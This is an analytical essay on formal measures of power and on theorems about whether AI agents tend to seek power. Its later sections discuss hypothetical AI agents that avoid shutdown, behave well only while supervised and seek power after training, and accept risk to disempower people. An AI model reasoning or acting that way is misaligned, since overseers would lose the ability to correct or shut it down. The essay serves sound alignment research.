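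The excluder's revelation also depends on its arbitrary choice of which outcome to rule out for each goal. If it rules out a different outcome for each goal, revelation is 0.415 bits. If it rules out outcome 2 when it wants outcome 1, and outcome 1 otherwise, three goals lead to the same behaviour and revelation falls to 0.270 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the term aliasing for different goals leading to the same behaviour. They distinguish it from ambiguity, in which different behaviour leads to trajectories that an observer cannot tell apart.

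### Influence without revelation, and revelation without success

The inequalities hold in only one direction. On the board of useless switches, the person has 9 bits of empowerment but cannot reach any goal. Every attempt fails in the same way, so the trajectory reveals nothing about which goal the person had, and revelation is zero. Every capability is also zero, so the goal-attainment score is minus infinity. When the goals are open instead, empowerment is lower, but revelation and goal-attainment power are both 2 bits.

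The difference grows with the number of switches and steps. With 100 switches and ten steps, the board gives 66.6 bits of empowerment, compared with 5.4 for the open goals.

Goal-attainment power ranks the open goals above the board only because the list of goals leaves out the switches. If every state in the model were a goal, the board would rank higher again, because the person can reach more states by flipping switches than by moving to the open goals. Nobody would then need to write a list of goals, but the measure would again count useless influence as power.

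High revelation does not guarantee success, as a scrambled interface shows. Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals, and an interface delivers the one they ask for 90% of the time. The rest of the time, it fails in a way that does not depend on the request. An observer learns the person's goal in 90% of cases and nothing about it in the others, so revelation is 0.9 bits.

Now suppose someone swaps the two results, while the person continues to use the interface as before. The observer can still work out the goal, because each result now indicates that the person wanted the other one, so revelation remains 0.9 bits. But the person never gets what they want, so their capabilities fall from 0.9 to 0, and the floor from attainment falls from 0.531 bits to 0.

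The example assumes that the person doesn't adapt. If they notice the swap and start asking for the opposite of what they want, they will succeed 90% of the time again, so their capabilities return to 0.9. Whether a scrambled interface lowers goal-attainment power therefore depends on whether the model of the person includes what they know about the interface and what they could learn.

### How often the measures agree

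To compare the measures in situations not designed to separate them, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person chose once among eight actions, each with its own randomly drawn probabilities for five outcomes. The five outcomes were also the goals, and the person always took the action most likely to produce the one they wanted. The simulation used a ζ of 1 and no discounting.

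The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. In a third of the states, at least two goals led the person to choose the same action. But this aliasing accounted for an average of only 0.138 bits of the observer's remaining uncertainty, compared with 1.687 for ambiguity, mainly because the actions' results were so random.

The researchers then used Kendall's tau to compare how the measures ranked the 50 states in each environment. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree and disagree on equally many pairs. In this simulation the floor rises whenever goal-attainment power rises, so the two measures rank states identically.

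| Measures compared | Average Kendall's tau | Environments where both pick the same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and floor from attainment | 0.619 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and floor from attainment | 0.581 | not reported |

Without ties, a tau of 0.581 means that empowerment and goal-attainment power order about 79% of pairs the same way. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so the agreement on the best state is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make it sound by comparing it to a coin flip. When the top picks differed, they were usually close. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for revelation.

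Agreement was lower in larger environments. The average tau between empowerment and revelation was 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions, but 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the set-up also favoured agreement. Every outcome was a goal, so there were no useless switches, and no interface was scrambled. Because ζ was 1, the simulation also does not show how much a preference for reliable goals would change the rankings.

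## Power when other agents also act

Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but are so deferential that if anyone suggested different toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend has absolute power over the order, because each could get any pizza for certain just by asking.

This works because Tarsney treats what other people would do as a fixed part of the agent's surroundings, like the chance nodes in a decision tree. Computing POWER, empowerment or goal-attainment power also requires some account of what the others will do. Alpha-effectivity does not, because it counts only what an agent can guarantee whatever the others do. By that standard, none of the friends has any power over the pizza, since the others could always insist on something else. Max Weber's definition of power is closer to this stricter view. Who Rules America's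 *Studying Power* gives it as the chance of realizing one's will even against the resistance of others.

### A vote among three people

Suppose three people vote on a proposal that passes if at least two vote yes. No voter can force either result, because the other two can outvote them. To say more about a single voter's power, we need an assumption about how the other two will vote.

If the other two voters each decide by tossing a fair coin, they both vote yes with probability 1/4, both vote no with probability 1/4, and split with probability 1/2. The proposal then passes with probability 3/4 if the third voter votes yes and 1/4 if the third voter votes no. The difference, 1/2, is the probability that the other two split, which is the only case in which the third vote matters.

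This number is the voter's Penrose–Banzhaf measure. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) defines it as the share of all possible divisions of the votes in which the voter is decisive, meaning that they could have changed the result by voting differently. This share is the probability that the voter is decisive if people vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way.

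The political scientist Robert Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, defined power as a relation between people. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* sets out his formula for the amount of power that A has over B:

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w).

If we replace B's action with the result of the vote, the voter's power is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, the same as the Penrose–Banzhaf measure.

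Now suppose the proposal needs all three votes. If the others still toss coins, a yes vote passes it with probability 1/4, and a no vote defeats it for certain.

| Measure, for one voter | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Proper events the voter can force | none | the proposal fails |
| Penrose–Banzhaf measure | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| POWER, uniform utilities | 0.583 | 0.542 |
| Empowerment | 0.189 bits | 0.145 bits |
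| Goal-attainment power, ζ = 2 | 0.170 bits | 0.087 bits |

Ranking by forced events puts the voter higher under unanimity, because a veto lets the voter guarantee that the proposal fails. The four numerical measures put the voter higher under majority rule. Inclusion doesn't rank the two rules, because the voter can set the probability of passage anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4 under majority rule and anywhere from 0 to 1/4 under unanimity, and neither range contains the other. POWER has to agree with the Penrose–Banzhaf measure here, because with two outcomes and uniform utilities POWER equals 1/2 + d/6, where d is the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, the difference the voter can make to the probability of passage.

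The numerical ranking depends on how likely the other voters are to vote yes. If each of the other two independently votes yes with probability p, the voter is decisive with probability 2p(1 − p) under majority rule and p² under unanimity. Majority rule gives the voter more influence when p is below 2/3, and unanimity does when p is above it. When p is 0.9, the probabilities are 0.18 and 0.81.

### Influence and agreement

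Voters often think alike, and the Shapley–Shubik index allows for this. As *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) explains, the index corresponds to assuming that every total number of yes votes is equally likely. This happens, for example, when all the voters share the same probability p of voting yes, and p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Two of the three voters then disagree with probability 1/3, down from 1/2. *Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008) recommends the Penrose–Banzhaf index when people vote independently and the Shapley–Shubik index when a common belief affects them all.

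When voters share a common belief, Dahl's formula can be misleading. One person's yes vote is then evidence that the others favour the proposal too, so the proposal passes with probability 5/6 if that person votes yes and 1/6 if they vote no. The difference is 2/3, twice the probability that the vote is decisive, and half of it comes from agreement among the voters. To isolate influence, we have to change one person's vote while keeping the others' fixed.

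The philosopher Brian Barry separated the two by distinguishing luck from decisiveness. As *Power and luck* (2012) recounts, he defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as how much trying adds to that probability. In the table, "without trying" means deciding one's own vote by coin toss.

| The three voters | Luck | Added by trying | Probability of getting one's way |
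|---|---|---|---|
| Vote independently | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Share a common belief | 2/3 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

Voters with a common belief get their way more often but have less influence. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* reports the same pattern in the systems it studies. The values in the middle column are half the probability of being decisive, because a coin toss produces the right vote half the time.

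### POWER in games

Stavrianos (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended POWER to situations with several players in a project that Turner mentored. Each player receives a goal at random, and the players' goals may be correlated. They then choose their actions without seeing one another's choices, and each receives a reward that depends on everyone's actions and on that player's own goal. A strategy profile, σ, specifies how every player acts for each goal they might have. Player i's power is then

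POWER(i, σ) = the average, over i's possible goals, of the highest expected reward that i can get if the others follow σ.

Stavrianos illustrates the definition with a team project. Your POWER is highest if your teammates always do whatever best serves your goal, and lowest if they always sabotage you. Most teams are somewhere in between, and his main example of this is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies.

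Because goals can be correlated, this measure counts luck as well as influence. Suppose each of the three voters votes for the result they want and gets a reward of 1 if it wins and 0 otherwise. A voter's POWER is 3/4 if preferences are independent and 5/6 if the voters share a belief, even though each vote is less likely to decide the result then.

The main theorem is that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only in a Nash equilibrium. This is because each player's best response earns at least as much as the strategy that player actually follows, and the strategies they actually follow earn c in total. The two totals are equal only if every player is already playing a best response.

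In matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, c is 1.

| Strategies | Matcher's POWER | Mismatcher's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both toss fair coins | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Matcher always plays heads, mismatcher tosses a coin | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Both always play heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, the matcher wins by staying with heads, and the mismatcher could win by switching to tails. Each score describes what one player could do if the other's choice stayed the same. As with the friends' absolute power over the pizza, the players could not both use this power at once, because only one of them can win.

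Under this definition, a player does not gain POWER by improving. When the matcher switches from always playing heads to tossing a coin, the matcher's own score stays at 1/2, because the definition already assumes a best response, while the mismatcher's score falls from 1 to 1/2. Stavrianos concludes that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter. Bad players are still no better off as a group, since their rewards add up to c. Their total POWER exceeds c because it includes opportunities to exploit one another's mistakes.

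At the opposite extreme, all players receive identical rewards. Stavrianos suspects that each player's POWER is then as high as any behaviour by the others could make it, but this is not true of every strategy profile. Suppose two friends each get 1 if they meet at a good café, 1/2 if they meet at a mediocre one, and 0 if they miss each other. If both habitually go to the mediocre café, neither gains by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 1/2. A follow-up, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, correctly makes the weaker claim that the combination of actions that maximizes the common reward is also individually best for every player.

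### Two agents in a maze

Many agents have goals that are neither opposed nor shared. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) studied such agents in *Instrumental convergence*, using a simulated maze of 31 cells. One agent stood for a human and the other for a powerful AI system. They drew the agents' rewards independently, so one agent's goal carried no information about the other's.

The human agent first learned the best strategy for each of its possible goals while the AI agent moved at random. Those strategies were then frozen, and the AI agent learned its best responses to them. This order reflects the assumption that a powerful AI system would learn much faster than people do. Each agent's POWER was then calculated for every combination of positions. The human agent's score uses its frozen strategies, which are no longer the best available to it.

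The human agent had less POWER when the AI agent had more options nearby. For example, with the human agent in the same cell, its POWER was 0.680 when the AI agent stood in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI agent stood at a junction. Across all positions, the two agents' POWER was negatively correlated.

| Discount factor γ | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
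| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking made the correlation more negative for far-sighted agents but less negative for short-sighted ones, because both short-sighted agents lost options when they stood next to each other and so did better apart. The AI agent's POWER was highest when the human agent was in a dead-end corridor and the AI agent was close enough to shut it in. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9.

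Agents with unrelated goals compete even when neither can get in the other's way, because the experiment makes each agent's reward depend on the positions of both. Whenever one agent moves, the rewards available to the other change. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell and the agents could share cells, each agent's POWER would depend only on its own position, and the correlation over all 961 combinations of positions would be exactly zero. The conflict in the left-hand column therefore comes from rewards that depend on the other agent's position, while the right-hand column also includes conflict over space.

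The researchers also varied how similar the agents' goals were. On a three-by-three grid, the correlation between the agents' POWER was about −0.5 for independent goals and 1 for identical ones. It reached zero when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2. Harris describes the results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples. The results are also limited because the human strategies were held fixed, while real people would respond to what an AI system did.

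### Other agents as noise

Calculating empowerment also requires a model of how other agents act. In matching pennies, suppose a player's sensor shows only whether the coins match. If the opponent always plays heads, the player's choice determines the reading, so empowerment is 1 bit. If the opponent tosses a fair coin, both readings are equally likely whatever the player chooses, so empowerment is 0.

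Shah and colleagues use this idea to extend empowerment to groups. They treat everyone else's actions as noise in the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor reading. The agents take turns choosing the distribution of actions that carries the most information given the current noise, until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can improve by changing alone. Matching pennies has more than one such equilibrium. If both players toss coins, neither has any empowerment and neither can gain any alone. If one tosses a coin and the other always plays heads, the player who tosses has 1 bit and the other has none, and again neither can improve alone. Shah and colleagues rely on conditions under which their procedure reaches a unique equilibrium.

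One test of the method used two pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum and sensed only its own angle. When both maximized their own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger agent tended to hold its pendulum upright while the tendon restrained the weaker one. Agents of similar strength could both reach the upright position, but each then generally had less empowerment than in the states where one agent dominated. When one agent instead maximized the other's empowerment, the agent it helped could get upright even when it was too weak to do so alone.

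A simulated flock of 125 agents showed that every member of a group can lose power at once. When the agents followed their neighbours, they all came to face the same way, and their average empowerment fell as each lost control over its heading. When each maximized its own empowerment, the average stayed much higher and the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a flock of 100, every agent except one leader maximized the leader's empowerment. The leader gained empowerment and moved against the rest of the flock, which gave up its freedom of direction.

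Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied how an AI assistant that helps a user affects a bystander. They generated 400 small grids with movable boxes, 100 for each of four sets of assistant abilities. They trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to pursue the goal it inferred the user had. They counted an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander had less empowerment with it than with an assistant that acted at random.

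| What the assistant can do | Disempowers the bystander when trained on the user's empowerment | Disempowers the bystander when trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The result in the last row again depends on an assumption about other agents. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant trained on the inferred goal froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant assumed that the bystander moved at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had already allowed for those movements and had less reason to stop them.

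Whether a bystander counts as disempowered also depends on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box there. This counted as disempowerment because the baseline was an assistant that moved boxes at random, which would sometimes have freed the bystander. It would not have counted if the baseline had been no assistant, because the bystander would still have been trapped.

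### When one agent's gain is another's loss

Power in Tarsney's sense is not inherently rivalrous, as the pizza example shows. He argues that power must become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to one another, because one agent can then get its way only if the others cannot prevent it. He leaves open the question of when most goals would lead an agent to try to disempower others.

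Two agents cannot have the power to force opposite events. So if one agent can force each possible outcome whatever the others do, the others cannot force any proper event, and at most one agent can have absolute power in this strict sense. Short of absolute power, agents can gain together by taking control from chance. Suppose a canteen stops assigning two colleagues their lunches at random and lets each choose. Each can now force events that neither could force before, and both can still force every event they could before.

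When we compare equilibria of constant-sum games with the same total payoff, one player's gain in POWER equals the others' combined loss. Away from equilibrium, or when goals partly coincide, the players' combined POWER can change. When goals are fully shared, another agent's power can be an advantage, since that agent will use it for the same end. However, Li and Dennis warn in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* that training a team only on its shared task can concentrate power in one agent, whose failure could ruin the result for everyone.

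Sometimes agents are rivals for power because of how it is measured. *Negative Representation and Instability in Democratic Elections* (2018) notes that voters' Shapley–Shubik indices always add up to 1, while their Penrose–Banzhaf measures generally do not. One voter's Shapley–Shubik index can therefore rise only if another's falls. When three voters switch from majority rule to unanimity, each voter's Shapley–Shubik index stays at 1/3, but each voter's Penrose–Banzhaf measure falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

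## What the rankings imply about power-seeking by AI

A ranking by power predicts what an AI system will do only if we add an assumption about its goals. Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for optimal agents in Markov decision processes before Tarsney's work. Later researchers extended them to agents that are not optimal and to agents whose goals come from training. Thorstad and Gallow doubt that these results give much reason to expect AI systems to take power from people.

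### When one state's options contain a copy of another's

Turner and colleagues describe an agent's options in a state by its visit distributions. A strategy's visit distribution lists how often the agent will be in each state, with a visit t steps away counting as γ^t of a visit, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, an agent that stays put forever makes 1/(1 − γ) = 10 discounted visits to its current state. If it alternates with a neighbouring state, it makes 5.26 discounted visits to its current state and 4.74 to the neighbour. The strategy's value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its state's reward.

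Let F(s) be the set of all visit distributions available from state s. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if some relabelling φ, which only swaps states in pairs, turns every member of F(s′) into a member of F(s):

φ(F(s′)) ⊆ F(s).

This is permuted inclusion restricted to paired relabellings, so the rotations that broke Tarsney's Proposition 3 cause no trouble here.

If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then most reward functions give s at least as much POWER as s′, written POWER(s) ≥most POWER(s′). "Most" here refers to all the distributions that result from starting with any bounded distribution over reward functions and reassigning the rewards among the states. At least as many of these distributions give s more POWER than s′ as give s′ more POWER than s. The starting distribution may consist of a single reward function, so the theorem also covers the rearrangements of one goal.

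A second theorem concerns which actions are optimal. Suppose the options after action a contain a copy of those after action a′, and the agent can reach the states that follow these actions only by taking a or a′ now. Then a is optimal for at least as many rearrangements as a′. Some condition like this is needed because, as an earlier example showed, the action that leads to more POWER can be optimal less often.

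The main example is an agent that starts between two rooms and can also shut down permanently. The right-hand room has an entrance that leads to two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left-hand room has the same layout, except that the agent can stay in only one of the two states and must leave the other at once.

Swapping each state on the left with its counterpart on the right turns every route through the left room into a route through the right room. The right room also has routes without a counterpart, because the agent can stay in either state. So whenever a reward function makes left strictly better than right, swapping the rooms' rewards makes right strictly better than left. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so right is strictly better under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as left is.

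The table shows what happens if the agent is very patient and rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

| First move | POWER once inside | Probability that this move is best |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand room | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Left-hand room | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Shutdown | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Thorstad presents the full order, with right above left and left above shutdown, as holding for every discount factor γ. This is not quite correct for left and shutdown, because the agent must spend a step in the left-hand entrance. Suppose γ is below 1 and every state has reward 1 except one, which has reward 0. Left then beats shutdown only when the 0 is on shutdown, but shutdown beats left when the 0 is on the left-hand entrance or on the one state where the agent could have stayed.

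For shutdown, Turner and colleagues rely on a theorem about agents that maximize their average reward in the long run. If such an agent can reach several permanent states, then for any one of them, most reward functions lead the agent to end up somewhere else. This is true of standing idle in the centre of a room as well as of being shut down. But a robot can pass through the centre of a room on its way elsewhere, while it can never leave shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether.

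### Agents that do not optimize

No training method finds the best strategy in a complicated environment, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the tendency to seek power does not depend on optimality. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns a choice. The tendency depends on whether changing the parameter can redirect the choice, a property they call retargetability.

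"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" illustrates its argument with Pac-Man. Suppose the player can die to a ghost, which he values at 10, eat a cherry, which he values at 5, or eat an apple, which he values at 0. He lets the ghost kill him. If the values of the ghost and the cherry are swapped, he eats the cherry, and if those of the ghost and the apple are swapped, he eats the apple. So each utility function that favours death has two counterparts that favour survival, and no two functions that favour death share a counterpart. In general, if n swaps work in this way, at least n times as many parameter settings (here, utility functions) lead to the larger set of outcomes as to the smaller one.

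The theorem covers a very wide range of procedures, though not one that always picks the ghost, whatever the parameter. Even a player who has no goals and picks one of the three endings at random satisfies it trivially, and survives with probability 2/3.

The prediction also depends on what the parameter assigns rewards to. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player's first move is up, down, left, right or jump. If the parameter assigns rewards to moves, at least four times as many settings favour one of the other moves as favour down, and this would be true even if going down were the only way to avoid death. If the parameter assigns rewards to what the player sees many steps later, most settings favour staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful.

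"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" suggests that better learning algorithms are more retargetable, meaning that changes to their rewards can steer them toward more outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the early deep-learning algorithm DQN never finds its way out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms stays in the first room for a key if the key is worth more than a sword elsewhere, and leaves if the two items' values are swapped. From this, the paper speculates that advanced training will produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward. The argument gives a reason to think that designers will be able to direct capable systems toward many goals, but not that they will choose among these goals at random.

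### Goals that fit the training data

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers agents whose goals belong to a "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for instance, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level, so its behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

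Suppose that a trained agent enters a situation from which it can't reach any state it visited in training, and that one of its options is to shut down. Training has put no constraint on the rewards of the new states, so rearranging them gives another goal in the set. The proof then works by swapping two rewards:

1. Shutting down yields a reward r once. Another state yields q at each visit, and the agent can return to it often enough to make V discounted visits, where V is above 1.
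2. If the agent strictly prefers shutdown, r is greater than qV, and therefore greater than q.
3. After swapping r and q, returning to the other state is worth rV, while shutdown is worth only q. The agent now avoids shutdown.

If n states can take the role of the other state, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. Ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 90% if n is nine. n depends on how patient the agent is. If the agent can stay in a state that is k steps away, V is γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ), which is above 1 for states up to 22 steps away if γ is 0.9, and up to 459 steps away if γ is 0.99.

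Krakovna and Kramar's result depends heavily on one of their simplifying assumptions, that rewards are never negative. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the only alternative to shutdown is a state where the agent stays forever. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the agent prefers shutdown with probability 0.05, because the single reward for shutdown must be more than ten times the other state's reward to exceed the discounted total from staying there. If rewards are uniform between −1 and 0, it prefers shutdown with probability 0.95, because staying means a loss at every step.

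The other is that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. The CoinRun agent is evidence against this. If it had drawn its goal this way, its rewards in the new levels would have been unrelated to what it had learned, so it would have had no particular reason to run to the end. Instead, it carried over a simple feature of its training. That was the wrong goal, but people could have guessed it from the training levels.

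### What rearranged goals reveal about a real agent

Thorstad also objects more generally to counting rearrangements. An agent acts on the goals it has, so we can't directly infer what it will do from facts about rearranged versions of those goals. In one of his examples, an agent in front of the two rooms assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to each state beyond the left-hand entrance, 1 to each state beyond the right-hand entrance, and 0 to everything else. This agent shuts down. If it is perfectly patient, only 19% of the rearrangements of these rewards make shutdown the single best choice, but that matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other rearrangements.

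He compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Adding the options of blackmail, at −150, and murder, at −500, greatly increases the number of rearrangements of these values that favour a crime, but it does not make him any more likely to commit one.

An earlier paper, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), calls a related problem designer neutrality. If a theorem assumes almost nothing about the people who build a system, it can show at most that they need to use some judgement. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

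A better reply gives a reason that doesn't depend on rearrangements why training would produce power-seeking goals. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, starts from systems that plan in pursuit of problematic objectives. Since power helps with most objectives, he expects such systems to seek it by default. But he allows that it may not be very hard to train systems out of seeking power in unintended ways if people actively try. Human evolution involved no such effort.

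*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how training could strengthen a system's unwanted goals. A system with such goals would behave well for as long as it expected supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards, which would reinforce the goals that led to it. Once the system detected that training was over, it would seek power more directly.

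More recent work disagrees about how wrong the goals produced by training are likely to be. Thorstad grants that training often produces somewhat wrong goals. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys, and it ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But misalignment can be minor, as in a system that values green tea slightly too much. To be willing to disempower humanity, a system would have to give far too little weight to that harm, or value something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad thinks that training on broad material makes such extreme errors less likely.

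Thorstad supports this with a conversation in which he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands why the plan is wrong, but Thorstad's own 2024 paper distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation. A system that behaved well only under supervision would also have refused, so the refusal is little evidence that the model is morally motivated.

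Tarsney is unsure whether it will be hard to remove unwanted tendencies from AI systems. He claims only that if agents tend to seek power by default, designers should not be extremely confident before deployment that they have removed that tendency. He adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry. Used this way, the theorems give people who know nothing about a system's goals a starting point, which they should replace when they have evidence about what its training produced.

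### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

The theorems are mainly about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad points out that arguments for catastrophe need a much stronger premise, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Under this premise, a wide range of agents would probably pursue something, such as power, so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner and colleagues connect avoiding shutdown to power over others only by conjecturing that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

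If people control the off switch, an agent that wants to be certain of staying on must take away at least their power to turn it off. However, it could also make shutdown unlikely by doing what its owners want. Its choice would depend on how likely they were to switch it off even if it did what they wanted, and on what it would have to give up to stop them. The theorems do not include either quantity.

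Thorstad's Dreamland, the harmless network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, challenges even the result about shutdown. Dreamland would need only three connected states to contain a copy of the right-hand room, so by the same theorem most rearrangements would favour entering it. One could reply that an agent would value such similar states alike, but one would then have to argue that agents care more about differences in the outside world than within Dreamland. This is plausible for systems trained to act in the world, but it relies on a fact about training rather than a count of states.

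Gallow agrees that agents with randomly chosen desires tend to favour acts that leave them more choices later. He doubts that this favours disempowering people, because other thinking agents tend to present one with decisions, and a future without them might involve fewer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, of which three need people's cooperation, four would be blocked by people, and three are available either way. If ties between outcomes have probability zero, a random agent removes the people with probability 0.55. If four outcomes need cooperation and people would block three, the probability falls to 0.45. No theorem determines which case is closer to the truth.

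Gallow also finds a tendency to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent can choose between two certain outcomes and a fair coin toss between two others, and its desires for the four outcomes are independent draws from the same normal distribution. It prefers the toss with probability 0.30 and each certain outcome with probability 0.35, because the toss's value is an average of two desires and so is less likely to be extremely high. A plan to remove humanity might depend heavily on how people responded, which would make the agent less likely to choose it.

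The tendencies towards more later choices and towards predictability can conflict, because plans with many later choices are often less predictable. When asked which tendency would be stronger, Gallow said he had no idea. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, so 500 million is more likely than most numbers, but hardly anyone will say it.

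His argument is stronger against killing people than against controlling them. An agent that took over people's decisions but kept them alive could still reach many of the outcomes that require people. If its control were complete enough, it would also have the option of handing power back.

### Why near-absolute power is easier to predict

Most disputes over how to rank situations by power arise because taking power closes off some options while opening others. Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is most useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, because the agent then faces no such trade-off. It therefore does not matter that the rankings leave many other pairs of situations unranked.

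Absolute power is an idealization, but the value of a situation and the probabilities of a random agent's choices both change continuously with the available lotteries. A position that let an agent bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty would therefore be almost as attractive as absolute power. Tarsney expects such a position to tempt most agents, unless their prospects are already very good or seeking power has very large downsides.

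He contrasts this with a world of many powerful agents, like the human world today. Even the most powerful people cannot get close to absolute power, and trying to gain more is risky and can rule out things they may want, such as a quiet private life. In such a world, instrumental convergence may predict little about what AI systems will do.

Seeking absolute power is also more closely connected to disempowering others than avoiding shutdown is. Only one agent can have absolute power in the strict sense, so an agent that pursues it is also trying to take power from everyone else. The agent could still use that power to benefit them, so Thorstad's point that its goals matter still holds.

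### How much risk an agent would accept

Tarsney notes that an agent may accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach a more powerful position, but leaves the calculation of such risks to future work. The four-outcome cases make it possible to work out how large the risk can be. Put utilities on a scale where the agent's best outcome is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0, and let v be the value of its present situation. It can stay where it is or make an attempt that brings its worst outcome with probability p and absolute power otherwise. The attempt is worth 1 − p, so the agent makes it if

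p < 1 − v.

| What the agent wants | Risk it accepts as the excluder | Risk it accepts as the booster |
|---|---|---|
| One good outcome, the others worthless | below 2/3 | below 1/2 |
| Either of two good outcomes, the others worthless | below 1/3 | below 1/3 |
| To avoid one bad outcome, the others equally good | none | below 1/6 |

For any other goal, the limit depends only on a, the average of the four utilities on this scale. It is 1 − 4a/3 for the excluder and 2(1 − a)/3 for the booster. Since one outcome is worth 1 and another 0, a lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Every booster that prefers some outcomes to others therefore accepts any risk below 1/6. The excluder has no such minimum, because its limit falls to 0 when a is 3/4.

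If the four utilities are independent and uniform before rescaling, we can also calculate how many agents would make the attempt.

| Probability of the worst outcome | Excluders who make the attempt | Boosters who make the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.5% | 100% |
| 25% | 72% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0% |

Failure may be less bad than this. If an agent that fails only loses its influence, and an equal raffle decides the outcome, every booster that is not indifferent accepts any risk of failure below 2/3. The excluder that wants one outcome accepts any risk below 8/9, but the one that only wants to avoid an outcome still accepts none.

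The last agent takes no risk because it can already force what it wants. Its present situation is worth 1, and absolute power cannot be worth more. The same is true of any agent that can guarantee one of its favourite outcomes. If random agents can each guarantee either of two outcomes out of four, and none of them values two outcomes exactly equally, half of them are in this position. An agent takes risks because of the gap between its best outcome and what it can already expect. A weak agent with an easy goal may therefore have no reason to seek power, while a much stronger one with an ambitious goal may risk a great deal for it.

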